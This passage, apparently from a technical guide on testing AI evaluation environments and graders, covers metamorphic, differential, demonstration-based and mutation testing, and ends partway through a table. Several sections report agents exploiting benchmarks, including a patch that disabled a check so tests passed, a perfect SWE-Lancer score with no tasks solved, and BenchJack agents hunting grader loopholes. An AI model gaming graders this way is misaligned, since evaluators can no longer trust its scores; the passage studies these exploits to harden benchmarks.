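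The judge found no harmful answers in the harassment category under any of the instructions. This lack of variation made harassment appear to be the most reliable category, but a judge that couldn't recognise harassment would have given the same result. This is the all-zero problem again, since a judge that approves everything passes every paraphrase test.

A relation that requires the verdict to change can expose such a judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) rewrote acceptable answers so that they clearly broke the rules, and edited records of agents' runs in the same way. It also tested changes that shouldn't matter, such as extra blank lines, paraphrases and longer or shorter wording. No judge was reliable on every benchmark, and on most benchmarks layout changes reduced reliability more than wording changes did.

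On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 15 of 16 runs edited to meet the grading criteria but on only 11 of 16 edited to violate them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 12 of the first kind and 14 of the second. With so few runs, each verdict counts for more than six percentage points, so these results are better for finding weaknesses than for ranking judges. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 runs edited to violate the criteria, mainly because the editing model had safety restrictions.

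A relation that suits one judge can be wrong for another. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) therefore used a language model to devise separate relations for each judge. For a toxicity judge, the model took a neutral passage about a neighbourhood programme and added a sentence that belittled the residents' association without swearing. The toxicity score must not fall by more than a small allowance for random variation.

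The model proposed 133 relations for five judges. A panel of three GPT-5.2 verdicts rejected 25 because they didn't fit what the judge was supposed to measure, and another 31 were dropped because they had too few valid test cases. Of the remaining 77, 31 exposed at least one fault. Without the panel, the tester would have counted some correct verdicts as faults, but the panel is itself a language-model judge. Human labels provide some independent support for the method. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges of factual faithfulness by how often each satisfied the relations, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, compared with only 0.10 for a ranking based on the fixed tests from Dev and colleagues' harness.

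## Testing by comparing two implementations (differential testing)

A metamorphic relation compares two runs of the same program, so it misses any error that affects both runs equally. In a differential test, the tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same thing and investigates any disagreement. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* after several years of testing compilers at the computer maker Digital. Nobody could work out by hand what huge numbers of random test programs should print, so his team ran each one through several compilers and treated any differing result as a possible bug.

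People only have to look at the cases where the implementations disagree, and some of those are harmless. The C standard leaves some behaviour up to each compiler, so the team threw out test programs that broke the standard's rules. They also printed only a few significant digits, which hid differences in rounding.

Comparing two implementations of an evaluation environment uses the same algebra as comparing mirrored runs. Subtracting one implementation's cost from the other's cancels the correct cost, so the tester doesn't need to know it, but the subtraction also cancels any error that both implementations share.

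### Replaying one run in both implementations

1. Start both implementations from the same seed and check that their starting states match.
2. Give both the same recorded action.
3. Compare the state, observation, reward, cost and end-of-episode flags.
4. Repeat until something differs, then report the step, the field and the two values.

Both implementations replay the same recorded actions, as in metamorphic tests of an environment, so that the agent's choices can't make the two runs diverge. The first disagreement matters most because it may have caused the later ones.

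The same seed produces the same random events only if both programs use the same random number generator and draw numbers in the same order. A version written in another programming language often fails to meet these conditions. In that case, the tester can record the random events in one version, such as which tomato plants dry out, and replay them in the other.

On the 5×5 grid, suppose one version's cost code skips column 0 and a second programmer's version has no bug. A script moves the robot left twice, onto the hazard. Both versions return a cost of 0 for the first step, but for the second, the buggy version returns 0 and the correct one returns 1. The same comparison would expose code that skips only column 2 and code that always returns zero, both of which pass the mirror test. It also covers errors inside the environment, which Gou and Lu's step ledger can't detect.

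### Fast rewrites

Training an agent can take hundreds of millions of steps, so researchers rewrite slow simulators to run faster, often on graphics processors. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a language model write fast versions of five environments. The largest, a Pokémon battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code, cost an estimated $6 to translate.

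The researchers replayed 100 episodes of each environment in the original and the rewrite. They required exact matches, except on the running robot HalfCheetah, where they allowed differences of up to 0.001 per step.

Replays were poor at locating bugs. When the model had only whole-episode comparisons, it failed to produce a working HalfCheetah after 42 attempts, because the comparisons didn't show which part of the physics was wrong. When it also had tests of the individual parts, it succeeded in five attempts. In the Pokémon simulator, tests of single components caught 68% of the bugs, tests of components working together caught 24%, and full replays caught the remaining 8%.

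A hundred matching episodes is also limited evidence. If two implementations disagreed in 3% of episodes, 100 random episodes would all match about 5% of the time, so 100 matches can't rule out a difference of three percentage points in violation rates. Ruling out a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 3,000 matching episodes. Even then, a trained agent may reach situations that the replayed episodes missed.

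Karten and colleagues therefore also ran trained agents in both versions. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference in average score is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. For HalfCheetah, the margin was 100 points. Agents trained in the rewrite averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the original, a difference of 107. The paper marks this result as equivalent, but a difference larger than the margin can't pass the test. The difference doesn't show that there is a bug either, because scores varied widely between agents, with standard deviations of around 600.

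Testers who compare two implementations of an environment by training agents in them have to use the same training code for both. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five implementations of the training algorithm PPO on 56 games. Agents trained with three of them beat human players in half of their trials, while agents trained with the other two did so in less than 15%. A tester who used a different PPO implementation for each version of the environment could easily mistake a gap like that for a difference between the versions.

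A rewrite that matches the original exactly also copies its bugs. For example, an exact translation of Gymnasium's version 4 humanoid task would still have the bug that makes it report a contact cost of zero.

### New releases and ported benchmarks

Two releases of one environment are convenient to compare, since they usually accept the same actions and return the same fields. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes engineers at Google comparing versions of a program this way. Many differences will be intentional, so the tester has to check them against the release notes. The comparison can also fill gaps in the notes. For example, DeepMind's changelog didn't say which box positions had received the wrong wall penalty. Replaying runs in versions 1.4 and 1.5 that leave the box in each position would show which scores changed and by how much.

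Checking a benchmark that has been moved to a new framework is harder when the agent is a language model, because the model may act differently on each run. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ported more than 80 benchmarks to the Harbor framework. They ran the same agent and model several times on both the original and the port, then compared the average scores.

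If porting a benchmark makes four of its 200 tasks impossible, the average score falls by at most two points, which is easy to mistake for chance. Shi and colleagues found such a fault in their port of GAIA2 through human review. On all four tasks that reached the reviewers, the port never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out. Replaying the same recorded tool calls in both versions, task by task, would remove the variation caused by the model.

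The harness, which is the software around the model, must stay the same too. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing only the harness has moved scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Physics engines that disagree without a bug

*RFW-W* (2026) tested 2,257 simulated objects by dropping them from three heights and in five orientations in four physics engines. Each object passed or failed according to how far it moved, how much it turned and how deeply it sank into other surfaces. The pass/fail result was the same in all four engines for 80.8% of the objects. The closest pair, MuJoCo and Genesis, agreed on 94.2%.

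The choice of engine changed the verdict for nearly one object in five, but this doesn't show that any engine has a bug. Before building PHYFU, Xiao and colleagues considered comparing engines and found it problematic, because engines may model the same physical process differently.

Even two correct implementations of the same model can diverge if the motion is chaotic. Suppose rounding makes their results differ by 0.0000001, and repeated collisions double the difference every tenth of a second. After about 1.3 seconds the difference exceeds 0.001, and soon afterwards an object may land somewhere else. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes a small contact error in two engines, which made a tossed cube bounce slightly less than a real one. The error usually mattered little, but occasionally the simulated cube slid and settled on a different face.

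One remedy is to copy the state from one implementation to the other before every step. Differences then can't build up, so the tester can set a tolerance close to the rounding error. Both implementations must store the state in a comparable form. Even then, they can produce different results in a single step if one object is only just touching another.

A tester can also measure normal variation by running one implementation repeatedly from starting states that differ by about the rounding error. Disagreements between the two implementations count only if they are larger than this variation. *GAUGE* (2026) similarly compares engines with real objects, dividing each engine's error by the variation between repeated real trials. For an object on a turntable, the Isaac Sim engine's error was only 0.17 times that variation. For a bouncing ball, even the best engine's error was 15.6 times the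 variation, far too large to attribute to chance.

If neither approach works, the tester can compare violation rates over many runs instead of individual paths. As with averages in metamorphic tests, this can take thousands of runs of each version. Two different errors can also produce the same rate.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that runs driving scenarios in several simulators and searches for failures that occur in all of them. The method found such failures more effectively than testing in one simulator did. It screens out crashes caused by one simulator's peculiarities, but in a safety test it could also discard a real danger that only the most realistic simulator reproduces.

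### Two graders reading the same answers

Graders are easier to compare than simulators because the tester can store the agent's output and change only the grader. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same 900 responses to jailbreak attempts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Individual models labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses as compliance.

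The small model Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of another 900 responses as compliance. Its labels still matched the reference judge's 78% of the time, because most of the responses were clear refusals. Of the 128 responses that the reference judge had labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. Many of the attacks asked for harmful information in the form of a story or a historical account, and Llama seems to have misclassified responses in that form as evasive.

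The overall agreement rate hid this problem, but the count for each label made it obvious. The counts don't show which grader is right, though. People who labelled a sample of these responses estimated compliance at 28%, compared with 15% for the reference judge on the same sample.

Judges can also disagree without changing a study's conclusion. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how much of a model's refusal behaviour comes from a guardrail. Using a second judge lowered the measured attack success rate by 6.8 points on average and by up to 22, but the study's main comparison kept the same direction in all ten cases where the rates had room to change.

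Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several types of harmful request on which a panel of judges was nearly unanimous but didn't match the human labels.

### Accepted patches that behave differently

The most detailed differential test of a grader used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real Python project. The grader accepts the agent's change, or patch, if it passes certain tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared 877 accepted patches from three coding agents with the project developers' own fixes.

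The researchers first found that the grader ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. When they ran all of the projects' tests, 68 of the accepted patches (7.8%) failed. This lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

They then built a tool called PatchDiff to look for differences that no existing test covered. PatchDiff skips patches that are identical to the developers' fix. For the others, it traces which functions lead to the changed code and selects up to ten that the developers' tests call directly. It prompts GPT-4o mini with both patches and the surrounding code to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch and keeps only those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

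In one task, a program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check, but the agent disabled it whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error, so the agent's patch passed. PatchDiff generated a test with a coordinate that really was imaginary, which only the developers' version rejected.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 accepted patches, or 29.6%. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand:

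| Verdict on the agent's patch | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points (the abstract gives 6.2). If every undecided patch were also wrong, the estimate would rise to about 31%. Most were undecidable because the problem report didn't say what the program should do where the patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. The developers' fix is only one acceptable answer, so a patch that behaves differently may still be correct and needs a closer look.

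EvalPlus, an earlier project by Jiawei Liu and others, dealt with weak tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programs. It added tests using language models and altered versions of existing inputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish PatchDiff from such methods because PatchDiff aims its tests at the code where two patches differ.

The method would also apply to a safety grader. A tester would pair a run that the grader passed as safe with a reference run in which someone completed the same task safely. A language model would then write queries about the sandbox's final state that give different answers for the two runs, such as which accounts received money or who can read a certain file. If the user asked the agent to pay one bill, a list of recipients might show a second payment that the grader never checked.

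A person would still have to judge each difference, and many might be impossible to judge, as with the patches. For example, a user who asks for a report may not say whether the agent can save a copy in a shared folder. The tester would also need to compare the records of tool calls, because an agent could send a file to an outsider and then delete the sent message. If the reference run was unsafe, an agent that made the same mistake would pass.

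### Programmers who make the same mistakes

The value of a second implementation depends on how often it fails on the same inputs as the first. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of how often independently written programs fail together in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They were examining a method for making software more reliable, in which several such programs vote on each answer. They also criticised testing two versions against each other and assuming that both are right when they agree.

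Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

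Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California also failed on all of them. The published table doesn't show whether the two programs gave the same wrong answers. If they always did, comparing them would have exposed none of the Virginia program's failures.

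The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact mathematics but not always with rounded numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, because an earlier project had removed ambiguities from the specification.

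Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the voting method, and his former students objected that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing. They added that they could find no evidence that the critics' main experiment had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

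Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, for software that must be extremely reliable, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A second implementation is still useful despite the 1986 result, because it would expose any mistake that the first programmer made alone. But a million matching outputs are weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if the programs failed independently.

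AI has made second implementations easy to produce, but they still share mistakes with the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. In 87 pairs of programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

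The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than needed to contain them when they are nearly in a line. Some failures also came from the specification, which did not define how to measure an angle in borderline cases. Voting still helped, since groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs.

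### Two versions of the grid that are both wrong

Suppose the designers of the 5×5 grid want the robot to pay a cost of 1 for every time step it spends on a hazard. They write "each step onto a hazard costs 1" and give this sentence to two programmers. Both take it to mean that the robot pays only when it enters the cell. The tester puts a hazard in row 2, column 0, starts the robot in the middle of the grid and replays four moves to the left:

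| Time step | What the robot does | Cost in version A | Cost in version B | Intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to column 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Enters the hazard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Pushes against the wall and stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Pushes against the wall and stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The two versions match at every step, so the test passes. An agent in either version could stay on the hazard for the rest of the episode without further penalty, and more replays would also match. If one programmer had read the sentence the other way, the replay would have stopped at a mismatch at step 3, and the tester would have had a reason to ask the designers what they meant.

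## Testing with agents whose behaviour is known (demonstration-based testing)

In the last example, both versions of the 5×5 grid charged the robot once for entering the hazard instead of once per time step, so comparing them did not reveal the mistake. One of the designers could have found it with a script that keeps the robot on the hazard for three time steps. The correct cost, worked out by hand, is 3, but both versions would return 1.

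A run like this, whose correct verdict the tester knows beforehand, is a demonstration. In demonstration-based testing, the tester feeds demonstrations to the environment and checks that it returns the right verdicts. This can catch an error that affects every run and every implementation, such as a cost that is always zero. But someone has to work out each correct verdict, so a tester can't generate thousands of demonstrations as easily as thousands of mirrored maps.

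### Where the expected verdict comes from

DeepMind's grid suite includes 14 demonstrations for seven of its 11 environments. Each demonstration lists a random seed, a series of moves, and the reward and safety score that the environment should return. An automatic test replays it ten times with the same seed. *safe grid gym*, which adapts the suite to the Gym library's interface, reuses these demonstrations for its own tests.

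Leike and colleagues chose runs that show desirable behaviour, partly so that agents could learn from them. This makes the runs weak tests of the safety score. On the side-effects board, where DeepMind later corrected the wall penalty, both demonstrations have an expected reward and safety score of 39. Neither incurs a penalty, so both would pass even if the code never deducted anything. A third run that pushes the box into a corner would test the deduction, because its safety score should be 10 points below its reward.

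When a person plays the game, the suite's recording tool prints their moves and the scores the environment returned. If the person uses those scores as the expected ones, the demonstration has the same weakness as the suite's check on the tomato board, whose expected score someone probably copied from the program's output. The expected scores have to come from another source, such as the written rules.

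### Six agents to try

| Agent | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution or skilled human | Task completed, no violation | An impossible task or an overly strict grader |
| Agent that does nothing | Task not completed, no violation | Credit for leaving things as they were |
| Agent that acts at random | Task completed no more often than chance allows | Tasks that are easy to pass by luck |
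| Scripted unsafe agent | Violation | Missed violations |
| Safe agent that takes an unusual route | Task completed, no violation | False alarms |
| Adversary that looks for loopholes | Task not completed | Ways to score without doing the task |

*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks for construction companies, used the first two agents before testing any model. Its developers replayed the correct actions through the same harness and grader that the models would use, and the replay passed all 40 tasks. An agent that made no tool calls passed none. The developers conclude that nobody can solve a task by accident, but this is too strong, because doing nothing is only one of many ways an agent could pass by accident.

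ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, applies both checks to every test. Agents must rebuild a program that they can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, each test of their work must pass with the original program and fail with a dummy. Vetto's version of the benchmark adds AI agents that try to exploit each task, because a test can reject a dummy and still accept a shallow imitation.

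A random agent shows how much of a score could be luck. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses one as its lower reference point and an agent with direct access to the simulator as its upper one. If a model beat the upper agent at predicting what happens next, that would suggest a bug. In planning tasks, however, the upper agent uses a search method that doesn't always find the best plan, so a model could beat it without there being a bug.

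A random agent is also an easy way to check the cost counter in a safety test, because it should eventually enter a hazard. One user showed with random steps that the contact forces on Gymnasium's four-legged robot were still zero.

In safety tests, a do-nothing agent almost never breaks a rule, so a low violation rate means little unless the agent being tested also does its work. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on a SafeLife task with various penalties for side effects. On a score that combined reward and side effects, every one did worse than an agent that took no actions. A bug didn't cause this result, but without the comparison, a reader might not have realised how badly the agents had done.

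### Passing airline tasks by doing nothing

The best-known result from a do-nothing agent comes from τ-bench, in which agents handle customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse, but the grader only checks that the database hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks.

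The do-nothing agent passed only the impossible tasks, while the GPT-4o agent could fail those by making a forbidden change and pass others by doing real work, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o was useless. The overall score combines passes on impossible tasks with passes on the rest. If an agent passes 60 of 100 airline tasks, it may have passed all 38 impossible ones and only 22 of the other 62 (35%), or none of the impossible ones and 60 of the other 62 (97%).

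The benchmark's impossible tasks are the most relevant to safety because they are supposed to test whether an agent follows a rule when a customer asks it not to. But an agent can pass them without reading the rule. Developers could fix this by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replies with the entire database. It passed another 2% of the airline tasks, because the grader for those tasks only checks whether the answer contains the expected text.

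Researchers still use later versions of the benchmark. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which tests agents on τ³, counts an empty response from the model's provider as a failure. That rule would fail an agent that returns nothing, but it would not by itself fail one that politely refuses every request.

### A perfect score with no task solved

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has a reference solution for each coding task, taken from developers' real fixes. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks, because the benchmark didn't fully separate agents from the tests that grade them.

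Finding this flaw required an adversarial agent. The reference solutions show only that honest work passes, and a do-nothing agent would have correctly failed the tests.

Reference solutions are better for detecting tasks that have stopped working. In OSWorld's Chrome browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. A developer who replays the reference solutions before each evaluation can find and exclude such tasks.

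### Automated searches for loopholes

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and grades submissions. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers that the tested agent can access, and writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model in a real test.

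Across ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage because one flaw that affects a whole benchmark can matter more than dozens that each affect a single task.

The exploits an adversary finds also depend on what it can see. BenchJack reads the benchmark's source code, and exploited nearly all of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, three leading models that couldn't see the grading code attacked what appear to be the same 89 tasks and found exploits in 13 of them (15%). That result is the better guide to what those models could find during an ordinary test, though BenchJack's is a better guide to what a stronger model might find later.

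Shao and colleagues found that agents don't always use the shortcuts available to them, so neither figure is the share of published scores that are wrong.

### What 60 correct verdicts show

Demonstrations also provide estimates of a grader's sensitivity and specificity, which are both needed for the error formula. For example, a grader that flags 57 of 60 unsafe demonstrations has an estimated sensitivity of 95%.

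If it flags all 60, the estimate is 100%, but the grader may still miss some violations. Let $m$ be its miss rate, the share of unsafe runs that it fails to flag. It catches any one unsafe run with probability $1 - m$, and 60 independent ones with probability $(1 - m)^{60}$. To find the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1 - m)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

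A grader with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to catch all 60, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. For $n$ demonstrations without an error, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 demonstrations without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the grader misses one of the 60, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.7%.

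The same calculation applies to false alarms. A 5% limit on their rate is often too high, because false alarms can outnumber real violations when violations are rare. Measuring a violation rate of 1% or 2% therefore requires at least several hundred safe demonstrations.

These limits assume that the demonstrations are independent. Sixty replays of one script in a deterministic environment count as one observation. DeepMind's ten replays of each demonstration check that the result is repeatable, but they don't make the sample ten times larger.

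The limits also apply only to runs like those in the sample. Suppose all 60 unsafe scripts leak data by email, and the grader never checks shared folders. It flags all 60, so its miss rate for email leaks is probably below 5%. But if the agent under test uses shared folders for a fifth of its leaks, the grader misses at least 20% of the agent's leaks. Another thousand email scripts would lower the limit for email but would not test whether the grader detects leaks through shared folders.

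In the attack on terminal tasks, the researchers used a language-model judge to decide which passing runs were exploits, then checked the first 49 of the 323 environments in which it had found one. They confirmed all 49, so by the same formula, the judge's error rate for environments like these is probably below 6%. But the 49 were not a random sample, and if they came mostly from one benchmark, the 6% limit might not hold for the other environments.

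### Routes that nobody scripted

The main weakness of demonstrations is that designers can write them only for routes they think of, while an agent can take any route the environment allows.

An experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In τ²-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled the check, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this bug, so the team created runs that do.

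Each of the 1,120 reference solutions that call the tool was modified to suspend the line just before the call and reactivate it just after. The grader gave every run full marks while the tool still had the bug that let it add data to a suspended line, and failed every run once the bug was fixed.

The team built these runs after finding the bug, so the 1,120 isn't a count of wrong results. Real agents may rarely or never take this route. But the original reference solutions could all have kept passing indefinitely without anyone finding the bug.

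Testers can rely less on imagination by deriving test calls from the written rules. For each condition in a tool's description, Bellibatlu and colleagues' checker makes one call that meets the condition and one that breaks it. This would have produced a call on a suspended line even if nobody had suspected a bug. However, 96 of the checker's 180 checks on τ²-bench were inconclusive because no test call reached the necessary state.

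Agents themselves can also reveal unexpected routes. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) has several leading models attempt each task before accepting it, and reviews what they did. It redesigns the task if a model finds an unintended shortcut or if more than one answer is reasonable. The second check helps with honest agents that take unusual routes, a case designers easily forget. But a later model may find routes that none of the pilot models tried.

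### Adding each exploit to the set

Whenever someone discovers an exploit, the tester can add it to the set of demonstrations, repair the grader, and replay the whole set after every later change. This reliably stops an old loophole from reopening unnoticed, but the evidence is more mixed on whether it also protects against new ones.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* automates the process with three roles. An AI agent, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task, and another, the fixer, changes the grader to reject the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The researchers tested the repaired graders with exploits published by others. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the original grader in 62% of attempts and the repaired one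 in none. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, its rate of successful exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The KernelBench tasks in the experiment share one grader, so a repair for one task can protect them all, while Terminal-Bench tasks differ much more.

BenchJack's results also varied between benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked, but a new search often found others. The repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, for example, repairing individual exploits leaves too many others available, so developers have to separate the two.

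An unsuccessful search may only mean that the adversary was weak. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker was a small Gemini model that couldn't see the grading code. It stopped finding exploits after two rounds, so the procedure classified the task as robust. Without any hints, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro then succeeded in 20% of its attacks, down from 76% before the repairs. But Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61%, the same as before. The repairs may have blocked the kinds of attack that Gemini models tend to try.

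Repairs can also make a grader reject honest work. In the main KernelBench experiment, the solver was the reference solution, which doesn't use a standard function that the task's instructions recommend, so it kept passing when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. The final grader rejected every attack but also every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, it accepted 98% and 92% of the honest solutions, respectively, and still rejected all the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, where a language model acted as the solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

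In a safety test, this kind of overcorrection would appear as false alarms, so a tester who adds an exploit to the set should also add a legitimate run that resembles it. Sometimes no grader can tell the two apart. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container, an ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. To distinguish them, the developers would have to change the environment, not just the grader.

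Testers also can't use saved exploits to estimate sensitivity. If a tester has repaired the grader until it flags all 60 unsafe runs in the set, a score of 60 out of 60 is guaranteed and no longer supports the 5% limit. The tester needs a second set of unsafe runs that the people repairing the grader haven't seen. If they later use one of those runs for a repair, the tester has to replace it.

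## How much each kind of test catches, and what reading the logs adds

If every mirrored map matches and every demonstration gets the right verdict, the environment may have no bugs, or the tests may be too weak to find them. Mutation testing helps to tell which. The tester inserts a bug, runs the tests and checks whether any fail, then repeats this with many other bugs. The mutation score is the share of inserted bugs that the tests catch.

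We can insert five bugs, one at a time, into correct code for the 5×5 grid that adds 1 to the cost for every time step on a hazard. Two of the tests mirror or rotate random maps, and another replays runs in a second version of the grid. The last test is a single demonstration in which the robot spends three time steps on a hazard in row 2, column 0, so the cost should be 3.

| Inserted bug | Mirror | Quarter turn | Second version | Demonstration |
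|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips column 0 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Skips column 2 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Always returns zero | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Doubles every cost | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Charges only on entry, in both versions | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Mutation score | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

The second version and the demonstration have the same score but miss different bugs, so together they catch all five.

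The scores also depend on which bugs the tester inserts. If each of the five bugs skipped a different column, the mirror test would catch four and score 80%, while the demonstration would catch only the one in column 0 and score 20%. A mutation score is therefore informative only if the inserted bugs resemble the ones that programmers make.

### Bugs taken from real mistakes

In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues drew 11 kinds of fault from published lists of developers' mistakes. Their tool, RLMutation, can, for example, add noise to rewards, repeat an old observation or leave out the end of an episode. They trained 20 agents with each fault and 20 without, using three algorithms on two simple tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

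They then compared rules for detecting faults. The simplest rule pairs each faulty agent with a healthy one and reports a fault if, in at least 80% of pairs, the faulty agent's average reward is less than 90% of its partner's. This rule detected 44 of the 68 combinations of fault, task and algorithm. A statistical test on all the rewards together detected 49. A third rule, which also accounted for variation among healthy agents, detected more than 80% of the 68.

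Average reward was especially poor at revealing stale observations, missing them on both tasks with two of the three algorithms. On Cart Pole with PPO, the environment repeated the previous step's observation and reward throughout training, yet all 20 agents trained this way earned at least 90% of their partners' reward. Gou and Lu later found the same weakness when they injected faults, so a normal-looking reward is poor evidence that an environment works.

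A high mutation score can also come from bugs that are easy to catch. Six of the faults were so damaging that every test Tambon and colleagues generated caught them. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) therefore discarded bugs that were trivial to detect and bugs that made no detectable difference. They read 2,787 posts and code changes, sorted the real bugs into 48 types, derived 15 kinds of fault to insert, and built eight of them.

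To check whether the faults they inserted could be used to distinguish good tests from bad ones, the researchers compared an easy set of starting positions with a set chosen to make agents fail. On a simulated parking task, the easy set caught 20% of the faults on average and the hard set caught 95%. On the tasks where the researchers compared their tool with RLMutation, the easy and hard sets caught nearly the same share of RLMutation's faults.

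Both tools grade tests of agents, though, and mostly don't check the scoring. All eight faults in µPRL change training settings, such as how much the agent values future rewards. The bug reports it was based on include wrongly set end-of-episode flags and forgotten resets, but the tool inserts neither. Someone who wants a mutation score for a safety test has to write new faults in the grader, the cost signal or the tasks.

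### Six documented bugs and three methods

Documented bugs are a good source of such faults. The table below lists six of them, along with the method and the specific test that would have caught each one. The entries are inferences from how each bug works, not experimental results.

| Bug | Metamorphic test | Differential test | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
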